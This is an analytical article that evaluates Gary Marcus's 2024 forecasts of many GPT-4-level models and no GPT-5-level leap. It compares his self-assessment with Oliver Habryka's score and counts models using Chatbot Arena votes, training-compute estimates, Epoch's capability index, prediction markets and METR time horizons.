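# Gary Marcus's 2024 forecast of many GPT-4-level models and no GPT-5-level leap

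## What Marcus predicted, and how it was scored

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is among the best-known critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 10 March 2024 he posted seven short predictions for the year on the social network X. The first was "7-10 GPT-4 level models" and the second was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". GPT-4 is the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and most people assumed its successor would be called GPT-5. Marcus later judged all seven predictions essentially right. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the online forum LessWrong, scored the same list at Marcus's request and gave it 3.25 points out of 7.

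When Marcus posted the list, GPT-4 had only just lost its lead. Two days earlier, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* that almost all serious users had considered GPT-4 the most capable model for more than a year. In the four weeks before his post, four companies had released models that scored near or above GPT-4 on benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

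### Pretraining, compute and the doubts about scale

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The training program compares the predictions with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. Later stages turn the model into a usable assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

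Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of word pieces in the training text, so doubling both the model and the data quadruples the compute. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, so all the available figures are outside estimates. Marcus reproduced that passage of the report in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly 70 times its estimate for GPT-3, the 2020 model.

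That increase had brought a large gain in ability, and many in the industry expected the next one to do the same. Vox summed up the view as "scale is all you need." On this view, GPT-2 was not very good, the bigger GPT-3 was much better, GPT-4 was better still, and an even bigger model would fix the problems people complained about. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and compute grow, gave the expectation some quantitative support.

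Marcus had argued since 2022 that these curves were generalisations that would hold only for a limited time, unlike physical laws. He based this on the kinds of mistakes that models make. He had long held that neural networks are weak at reasoning, factual accuracy, compositionality (working out the meaning of a whole from its parts) and handling cases unlike those in their training data, and he expected these weaknesses to persist with more data and larger models. GPT-4 did not change his mind. In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, he called it both amazing and a failure. He wrote that it did astonishingly well on tests such as the LSAT and the GRE but solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability that he had described a year before its release. He was still making the case in Fortune (2025), using the example of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company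 xAI. Musk had said that it was trained with 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, yet it still sometimes made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling.

If scaling was becoming less effective, the leading company would stall and its rivals would catch up. The first two predictions therefore make up a single forecast, a plateau at about the level of GPT-4. Marcus spelled this out a few days after the post, in *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*. He wrote that Google and Anthropic had spent a great deal of money trying to beat GPT-4 decisively and that neither had managed it. He tentatively saw "convergence at GPT-4 levels". From there he went on to discuss price wars and OpenAI's lack of any large advantage, which are also among the seven predictions.

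### The seven predictions

The list, in Marcus's words and with the business terms explained, ran as follows:

1. "7-10 GPT-4 level models".
2. "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)".
3. "Price wars", meaning among the companies that sell access to models.
4. "Very little moat for anyone". A moat, in business language, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.
5. "No robust solution to hallucinations", the false statements that models produce as fluently as true ones.
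6. "Modest lasting corporate adoption".
7. "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways".

Marcus's first prediction, "7-10 GPT-4 level models", does not specify whether to count models or the companies that make them. A company may release several such models in one year, so counting models would give a higher total. The plain reading is models, but two other passages suggest companies. The seventh prediction repeats the range when discussing split profits, and only companies can split profits. In April 2025, Marcus (2025) also described his forecast, in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, as one of "many companies with similar models".

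It is also unclear whether the range covers only models released during 2024 or all models in existence at the end of the year. By Willison's tally, four models near GPT-4's level had already come out in 2024 by the day of the post, so a forecast about releases needed three to six more. If the count includes GPT-4 itself, the total was already five, and two more would have been enough. On either reading, part of the forecast had come true before Marcus made it. Marcus also did not define "GPT-4 level" by any benchmark, ranking or compute threshold, so anyone counting must first choose one.

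The second prediction is ambiguous because the bracketed remark about GPT-5 can be read in two ways. It may be a gloss on the claim that nothing massive will happen, giving the absence of a good GPT-5 as the most obvious form this would take. Or it may be the test of the claim, in which case only GPT-5 counts. For most of the possible outcomes the choice makes no difference. An impressive GPT-5 in the autumn of 2024 would have refuted the prediction on both readings, and a year with no GPT-5 and no other leap would have confirmed it on both. But if a massive advance arrives under another name, the prediction is false on the first reading and true on the second. OpenAI's reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, raised this possibility. The company released the first of them, o1, in September 2024 and announced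 a stronger one, o3, in December.

Marcus has since sided with the test. He told Habryka that he had used GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick and deserved credit because nothing had met it. One participant in that discussion pointed out that the truth of the prediction then depends on OpenAI's choice of brand names. If the company had sold o1 as GPT-5, the same events would have counted against him, or would at least have shifted the argument to whether the model disappointed.

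The words "or disappointing GPT-5" gave Marcus a second way to be right. This part could fail only if OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 before the end of the year and observers agreed that it was not a disappointment. Marcus set no measure for disappointment, and he already expected it. His first hypothesis in a post of 11 February 2024, quoted in *Three Hypotheses to Explain $7T* (2024), was that GPT-5 "is going to disappoint". When the model came out in August 2025, Marcus (2025) called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. He would presumably have said the same of that model eight months earlier and scored the prediction as a success. A GPT-5 as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3 would have been very hard to dismiss, so the prediction could have failed. But there was a wide middle range in which the outcome depended on who was judging.

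### Marcus's own score and his later definition

Marcus reviewed the list on 1 January 2025 in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He wrote that all seven predictions "were pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released or opened to broad scrutiny. He saw many models at GPT-4's level with incremental changes, and nothing that OpenAI considered worthy of the GPT-5 label. He also wrote that companies had adopted the technology far less than most people had expected, that profits were modest at best outside hardware makers such as Nvidia, and that most of the companies involved had lost money.

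Elsewhere in the review, Marcus said his forecast of a "year of AI disillusionment" was overstated and deserved partial credit. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. But he gave each of the seven March predictions a sentence or less and stated no criteria.

The same article comes closest to defining the second claim. Among his low-confidence predictions for 2025, Marcus wrote that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model that year, by which he meant "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". This definition does not depend on a model's name, which answers the objection about branding. It also sets a stricter standard in two ways. First, a model that leaps ahead in mathematics and programming but improves only a little elsewhere does not qualify.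 In the next sentence Marcus described o1 in much those terms, as quite good where developers can create high-quality synthetic data but only incrementally better than GPT-4 in other domains. Second, the community must agree that a leap has taken place, so the dispute over o1 would itself count in his favour.

Marcus wrote the definition for a forecast about 2025, after 2024 had ended and o1 and o3 were already known. It is good evidence of what he would accept as a massive advance, but much weaker evidence of what a reader in March 2024 should have understood. Applying it to the 2024 forecast would let him set the test after the results were known.

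### Habryka's score

To deal with vague predictions, Habryka wrote down the opposite of each one and asked which of the two looked more correct in retrospect. He made his comment between mid-April and early August 2025. In it he compared the December o3 results with the final ones, which OpenAI published in April, and in the replies, people mention that GPT-5 had still not come out.

| Prediction | Habryka's inversion, in short | His verdict | Points |
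|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-level models | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | False, but pointing at something real | 0.35 |
| No massive advance | There was a massive advance | False | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies can compete without frequent price cuts | True enough | 1 |
| Little moat | Leading companies hold a robust position | Ambiguous, leaning true | 0.8 |
| Hallucinations | None written | True | 1 |
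| Corporate adoption | Close to zero, or among the fastest in US history | Extremely false | 0 |
| Profits | Very low or very high, with very few or very many firms sharing them | Close to false | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **3.25** |

Marcus gave explicit fractions for the first, fourth and seventh predictions; the other entries show his "true" as 1 and his "false" as 0. He wrote that a total of 4 out of 7 would not be crazy and that even 5 was arguable, though he thought 5 would be stretching things.

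Inverting a prediction is useful because it forces a loose phrase to exclude something, and a prediction whose opposite nobody can state can't be scored. But whoever writes the inversion also chooses how to read the prediction. Habryka's opposite of the second prediction doesn't mention GPT-5, so he had decided before looking at any evidence that GPT-5 was a gloss on the prediction and not the test of it. If GPT-5 is the test, the prediction earns a full point and the total rises to 4.25. His scoring of profits has a similar problem, because he counted Nvidia's earnings although Marcus had explicitly excluded chip makers. One participant who rejected Marcus's complaints about the first two predictions agreed with him about chip makers. Habryka also argued, without relying on Nvidia, that only three of the companies building models mattered, far fewer than seven to ten.

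If Marcus's verdict counts as a full 7, the two totals differ by 3.75 points. Adoption accounts for 1 point, profits for 0.9 and the moat for 0.2. The remaining 1.65 points come from the first two predictions, for which Habryka gave 0.35 out of a possible 2. He counted more than twenty models where Marcus had allowed for at most ten, and he considered the reasoning models to be the massive advance Marcus had ruled out.

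Marcus replied that this reading was "incredibly uncharitable" and the product of motivated reasoning, and that the same treatment would find fault with almost any set of predictions. He conceded that 7-10 had been an underestimate but wanted credit for having been closer than the people around him. He offered to respond in more detail to a balanced study of his forecasts going back to a 1998 article. Comparing him with other forecasters is a different standard from Habryka's, because a forecaster can miss a stated range and still beat most contemporaries. Showing that requires a record of what those contemporaries expected, and neither man provided one in the exchange.

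Another participant suggested wording that would have avoided most of the quarrel over the second prediction. Marcus could have written that in 2024 nobody would publicly release a system as far beyond GPT-4 in broad capabilities as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3, with the gain apparently due to larger pretraining. This version sets a standard of comparison, requires a public release and excludes progress from other methods. The participant thought it would have been fairly clearly correct, and that few of the people he knew would have bet against it.

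## How many GPT-4-level models appeared in 2024

The four new models that Willison had listed just before Marcus's forecast varied in strength. Google's Gemini 1.5, announced on 15 February, could take in a million tokens (word pieces) at once, nearly eight times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, came out on 26 February. Willison thought it might not quite outperform GPT-4 but put it in the same class. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, and people he knew who evaluate models closely considered it the first model clearly better than GPT-4. Inflection-2.5 came out on 7 March with benchmark scores close to GPT-4's. Two weeks later Microsoft partly acquired Inflection, and Willison thought the model was unlikely to be developed further.

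In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published in April 2024, Marcus counted about five to seven recent models on a par with GPT-4 and none clearly ahead. He saw signs of a plateau in this and in the small gains from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the New York Times word game Connections. Seven was already the low end of the range he had predicted for the whole year. With more than eight months left, his forecast of the number of GPT-4-level models was far more likely to prove too low than too high.

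Meta released its downloadable Llama 3 models in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in July. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and a much improved version with the same name in October. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 arrived in September, and xAI's Grok-2 was also out by the end of the year. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its V3 model on Christmas Day. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) reported running Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered GPT-4 class, on a laptop nearly two years old. A year earlier, he had assumed that such a model needed a data-centre server.

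So there were many. The count below uses three tests of GPT-4's level: users' votes, training compute and a benchmark index.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. On 31 December 2024, Willison found 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

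The figure of 70 overstates how many models count towards Marcus's forecast. The leaderboard lists updates and size variants separately, so one company can hold many places with closely related models. The figure also includes every model on the board at the end of the year, regardless of release date. These problems affect the number of organisations less, although that number includes OpenAI, which leaves 17 rivals. Among them are Princeton University and small companies such as Reka AI and NexusFlow.

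Votes also measure which answer people like. On an everyday request, a friendly, well-formatted reply can beat a more accurate one, and few users submit problems hard enough to separate strong models. A model that outranks GPT-4 on the leaderboard may therefore still be worse at mathematics or programming. Willison called the leaderboard a "vibes-based evaluation", though he still thought it was the most useful single place to look.

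### Training compute

Habryka counted models by training compute instead. Epoch AI had listed 33 models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and he counted 20 that he took to be from 2024. Epoch had found another 22 models that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. Habryka argued that many of these would match GPT-4 anyway, because developers had learned to get more from the same compute, so he wrote "20+".

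His count of 20 is too high. Epoch's list has no release dates, and several of his entries belong to other years. Inflection-2 came out in 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and released Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. He also included o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Epoch thinks was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Removing these five leaves 15 language models from 11 makers, or 16 models if Gemini 1.0 Ultra counts as a 2024 release because the public first got access to it in February 2024.

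The line is also low, at about half of Epoch's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Only seven of the 15 models have an estimate at least as high as GPT-4's: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large 2, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI's o1 has no estimate, but Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which would bring the count to eight. Marcus would therefore be right if the line were set at GPT-4's own training compute. That line would exclude Claude 3 Opus, which many people saw as the first model to beat GPT-4, because its estimate is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

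These estimates are too rough for such a fine distinction. Where a company discloses a model's parameter count and amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly directly. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch used models with known compute to fit a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute. It then read off the compute corresponding to the undisclosed model's score on each curve and took the median. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, on the other side of the threshold. Because the estimates for closed models come from benchmark scores, counting those models by compute partly means counting them by benchmark performance.

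Even perfect figures for training compute wouldn't show how capable a model is. The list omits DeepSeek-V3, which scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's capability index, but includes Mistral Large, which is listed at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores well below GPT-4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because it stops separating the best models once they score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a way to put results from different benchmarks on a common scale. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, so models that have taken only one can also be compared. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41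 benchmarks, and Google DeepMind funded the paper.

The calculation borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%.

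Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.19. In the table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of 1 September 2026, 24 models released in 2024, from nine makers, score at least that much. OpenAI made eight of them. Its eight rivals made the other 16, with four each from Anthropic and Google, two each from Meta and Mistral, and one each from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI. The running total reached seven with Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July and passed ten on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

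Some of the 24 are updates. The table has three versions of GPT-4o and two each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. Merging these, and treating o1-preview as an early o1, leaves 18. One could also exclude models far ahead of GPT-4 because they aren't at its level. Epoch gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 120.78 to 130.06, and 14 of the 24 fall between its central score and the top of that range. Either adjustment leaves more than ten models.

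Uncertainty about the scores matters more for individual models than for the total. Claude 3 Opus scores 0.32 points above the March 2023 GPT-4's 126.19, with a range of 122.14 to 128.87. Only six of the 24 models have ranges entirely above 126.19, and 17 could turn out to be slightly below it. The other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has no range because its score is fixed by definition. But six models that score just under 126.19, including Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Amazon's Nova Pro, have ranges that reach above it, so the errors partly cancel in the total.

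Whether two Llama models count as GPT-4-level depends on the threshold. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores only 121.92 in Epoch's table.

| Model | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.92 | 115.98–124.24 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 122.56 | 117.28–125.56 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 128.97 | 124.67–130.76 |

Llama 3 70B is therefore a GPT-4-level model by the June standard but not by the March one. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI where the March GPT-4 would score 50%, the formula gives Llama 3 70B about 32% and Llama 3.1 405B about 64%. With WeirdML's gentler slope, the figures would be 43% and 56%. The larger Llama's central estimate is above those of both GPT-4 versions. Its whole range lies above the June version's range but overlaps heavily with the March version's. Using the lower June standard raises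 the year's total from 24 models to 33 and adds Amazon as a tenth maker. One of the 33 is a GPT-4 Turbo that has a November 2023 label in the table but a January 2024 date.

The index also has weaknesses. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and many of the smaller developers on Chatbot Arena are missing. Epoch acknowledges that companies can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Microsoft may have done this with Phi-4, a very small model that scores 131.04, higher than Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft is also the only one of the nine makers that was not among Willison's 18. Scores shift a little as new results come in, and Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The next revision might erase a margin as thin as that of Claude 3 Opus, but it is much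 less likely to bring the total, now more than twice the top of Marcus's range, back within that range.

### The dispute over "7-10"

The results under each rule look like this:

| Rule | Models | Makers, including OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Above the March 2023 GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | 70 | 18 |
| At least 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 11 |
| At least GPT-4's estimated compute | 7, or 8 with o1 | 7 |
| ECI of at least 126.19 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 24 | 9 |
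| ECI of at least 121.92 (GPT-4, June 2023) | 33 | 10 |

As a forecast of the number of models, "7-10" was too low by every rule except the strict compute rule, and errors in the estimates could most easily overturn that rule's result. It was much more accurate as a forecast of the number of companies. Both versions of the ECI count give a number of companies within the range, and 11 companies made models above 10^25 FLOP, which is just outside it.

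Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, reached nearly the same range as Marcus, though he was no sceptic and Marcus had criticised him in April for overstating the rate of progress. In One Useful Thing's *What just happened*, published on 19 December 2024, Mollick wrote that there were now "between six and ten" models of GPT-4's class, up from one a year before. He named ten, each from a different maker: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Mistral. He then mentioned Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 as further models at GPT-4's level, so his number is only right as a count of leading models, one for each company, which is how people often talk about the field.

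Habryka counted models and gave the forecast 0.35 of a point because he thought Marcus had missed, but not by a large factor. On the corrected compute list the count is 15, against Marcus's maximum of ten, which is a smaller miss than Habryka thought. On the ECI, the count is back above 20.

Marcus argued that he deserved more credit because hardly any such models existed when he wrote, and people were surprised to hear him say that they would become widespread. His argument has some merit. In December 2023 Willison wrote that nobody outside OpenAI seemed to know how to build a GPT-4. In Epoch's table, Claude 3 Opus is the only model from a company other than OpenAI that was out by the day of Marcus's post and scores at or above the March 2023 GPT-4. The table has no score for Inflection-2.5 or the February version of Gemini 1.5. But four contenders were already on the market, so predicting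 many GPT-4-level models was less bold than it would have been three months earlier.

Another participant in the discussion thought that the two men moved in different circles. He recalled that people in his own circle commonly expected dozens of GPT-4-level models by mid-2023, based on estimates of GPT-4's compute and projections of Nvidia's chip production. A forecast of 7-10 looked cautious to them but daring to the people around Marcus. He cited no forecast from the time, so this is one person's recollection against another's. He thought Marcus deserved credit for having been closer than his own peers, and that people who had guessed higher deserved more. In his view, Marcus lost the point because he gave an upper bound, and Habryka would have had to give him the point if he had written "7+".

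## Why no GPT-5 appeared in 2024

There is better evidence of what other people expected for the second prediction than for the first. Marcus told Habryka that "practically everybody thought GPT-5 was imminent" and that he had taken a risk by disagreeing. Habryka doubted this because almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and he thought that precedent alone made a release by the end of 2024 an aggressive forecast.

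### What people expected

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of its probability. In January 2024, traders in one market put the chance of a GPT-5 release before January 2025 at 76%. A related series of questions implied a median release date of September 2024. Marcus was therefore right that most of these forecasters expected the model within the year.

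By May, the median forecast had slipped to December. In September, after OpenAI had released o1-preview, traders in Manifold's play-money market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a release before January 2025 a 23% chance. By December, another Manifold market stood at 2%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, H559 (2023) had opened the question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* the day after GPT-4 came out. It resolved on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.

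Odds of 76% for a release implied a 24% chance of no GPT-5 in 2024, so a flat forecast of no release would have been bold in January. Marcus's March forecast was safer because it also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, a possibility the market odds did not cover. He omitted that possibility in January 2025, when he wrote in *AGI isn't coming in 2025* (Marcus, 2025) that he had predicted GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024.

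Marcus did flatly forecast that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024, but not until June. In *GPT-5… now arriving Gate 8, Gate 9, Gate 10*, he collected failed predictions of its arrival from X and wrote that he was "more confident than ever" that it would not come that year. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had only just begun training its next major model, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said that "PhD-level" models were 18 months away. The June forecast was clear and correct, but the evidence for it was much stronger than in March.

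Others doubted an early GPT-5 because of the chips it would need. The participant who had suggested sharper wording for the second prediction thought growth in compute and better algorithms could take the field only to about "GPT-4.65" by the end of 2024. A whole version number had usually meant about a hundredfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods), so 4.65 corresponds to roughly 20 times GPT-4's effective compute.

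Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives figures that support this view. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run of the same length with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 H100s. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP, about 48 times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 chips.

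Given these numbers, OpenAI could hardly have repeated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by pretraining alone in 2024, no matter how well scaling still worked. It could have called a smaller improvement GPT-5, and the people trading at 76% may have expected that.

### Marcus's case for diminishing returns

Marcus based his forecast on his doubts about scaling, and in April 2024 he tried to support them with data. OpenAI had just published a chart comparing its latest GPT-4 Turbo with other recent models. Marcus wanted a longer history, so he plotted the MMLU scores of successive GPT models. The scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but only slightly after that.

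Marcus himself raised the main objection, that nobody can score above 100% and that, because benchmarks are imperfect, the practical ceiling might be 95%. He thought models had not reached it yet, and he was right, since OpenAI's o3 later scored 93%. But according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, a gain of 42 points. With a ceiling of 95%, the next model could gain at most nine points, so even an enormous improvement would have looked like a plateau on this plot.

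His second test, the New York Times game Connections, does not have this problem. Players sort 16 words into four related groups, and Marcus estimated that bright people score 90% or more, far above any model at the time. Scores rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, then modestly for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. This is better evidence that OpenAI's models had improved slowly since GPT-4.

Marcus's comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4 is weak evidence about scaling, however. It covers 13 months, while GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. More importantly, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, barely more than its estimate for GPT-4. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest a large increase in compute, and a model of about the same scale can't show what a much larger one would gain. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, which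 would make the comparison stronger evidence, but he offered this only as a hunch.

The phrase "diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. The usual scaling laws are power laws, so each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last, and returns have always diminished in that sense. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the real claim must be that models are doing worse than those laws predict. To test that claim, Marcus would have needed to plot performance against compute.

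### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, Amir Efrati of the trade publication The Information wrote on X that OpenAI's upcoming model, code-named Orion, showed that "GPT improvements are slowing down". Marcus quoted this in *CONFIRMED*, along with a similar remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and declared himself vindicated. In December, Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. Clark rejected the broader claim that scaling had hit a wall, because the techniques behind o3 gave developers another way to use compute.

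OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used more computing power and data than for any earlier release, but had stated in a white paper that the result was not a "frontier model". Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns, but OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model showed that scaling had not reached its limits. The Decoder, which reported his remarks, noted that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 in many areas.

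How far this supports Marcus depends on how much larger GPT-4.5 was than GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its estimate for GPT-4. It inferred this from benchmark scores, and given that method's average error, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.7. The method is also circular for this purpose, because if OpenAI used far more compute and the model improved little, the low scores would lead Epoch to underestimate the compute and so hide how little it had helped.

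Participants in the discussion with Habryka put the increase at about tenfold. Some of the difference may come from counting effective rather than raw compute. Peter Wildeford (2025), a forecaster, wrote in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that each half step in the GPT series supposedly meant ten times more effective compute. Three times the raw compute, used about three times as efficiently, would give roughly that increase. By either estimate, the increase for GPT-4.5 was well short of the nearly seventyfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

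One participant thought that Orion was "clearly supposed to have been GPT-5" and that OpenAI had cut the project short after technical trouble. Another asked what made this clear, since a tenfold increase fits the name GPT-4.5. The first relied largely on what OpenAI's public remarks seemed to imply. Wildeford reported a rumour that OpenAI had at some point considered giving the name GPT-5 to each of GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. The claim that Orion was meant to be GPT-5 is therefore an inference. If it is correct, OpenAI tried to build GPT-5 in 2024 and fell short, which is close to what Marcus expected. Otherwise, OpenAI may have planned an intermediate model.

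Transformer offers an explanation that doesn't require scaling to have failed. OpenAI lacked the chips for a full generational step, and reasoning training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, so it made sense to delay pretraining. The disappointment over GPT-4.5 fits Marcus's account, and Clark's concession supports a limited form of it. But the chip shortage would probably have prevented a full step in 2024 anyway, so GPT-5's absence can't confirm Marcus's reason for predicting it.

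### Whether GPT-5 was the leap

GPT-5 is a family of systems with a router, a component that sends each request to a reasoning or a non-reasoning model. One way to compare it with its predecessors is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

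chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Epoch AI used METR's original estimates to compare the generations. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a comparable 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has since revised the figures using more tasks, and the second increase is now the larger one.

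| | Original estimates | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Gain, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | about 23-fold, with the old GPT-3 figure |
| Gain, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | about 61-fold |

The revised ratios are uncertain. METR's 95% interval is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4. Pairing the low end for GPT-5 with the high end for GPT-4 still gives a 17-fold gain. The January figures also predate a correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, until March 2026, METR had mistakenly included a penalty term when fitting the curves. It is safest to conclude that the two steps were broadly similar in size on this measure and that GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4.

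Time horizons mostly reflect technical work, though, and Marcus's later definition of a GPT-5-level model required a leap across the board. Other benchmarks don't settle the matter. Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5 arrived, models had nearly maxed out most of the tests on which GPT-3 could score at all. It therefore measured each step with different well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled. This leaves room for large gains in both periods but makes their sizes hard to compare, and Epoch calls its choice of benchmarks subjective.

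Many users were unimpressed by GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without notice and that the router failed at launch. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Newport found the new model "just fine", better than earlier ones for some uses and worse for others. Marcus called it "just the latest incremental advance" and said it was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier.

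Obsolete objected that such verdicts compared GPT-5 with rival models only months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%. Wildeford thought GPT-5 disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations. He had predicted a METR horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and the original result of 2 hours 17 minutes was well within his margin of error.

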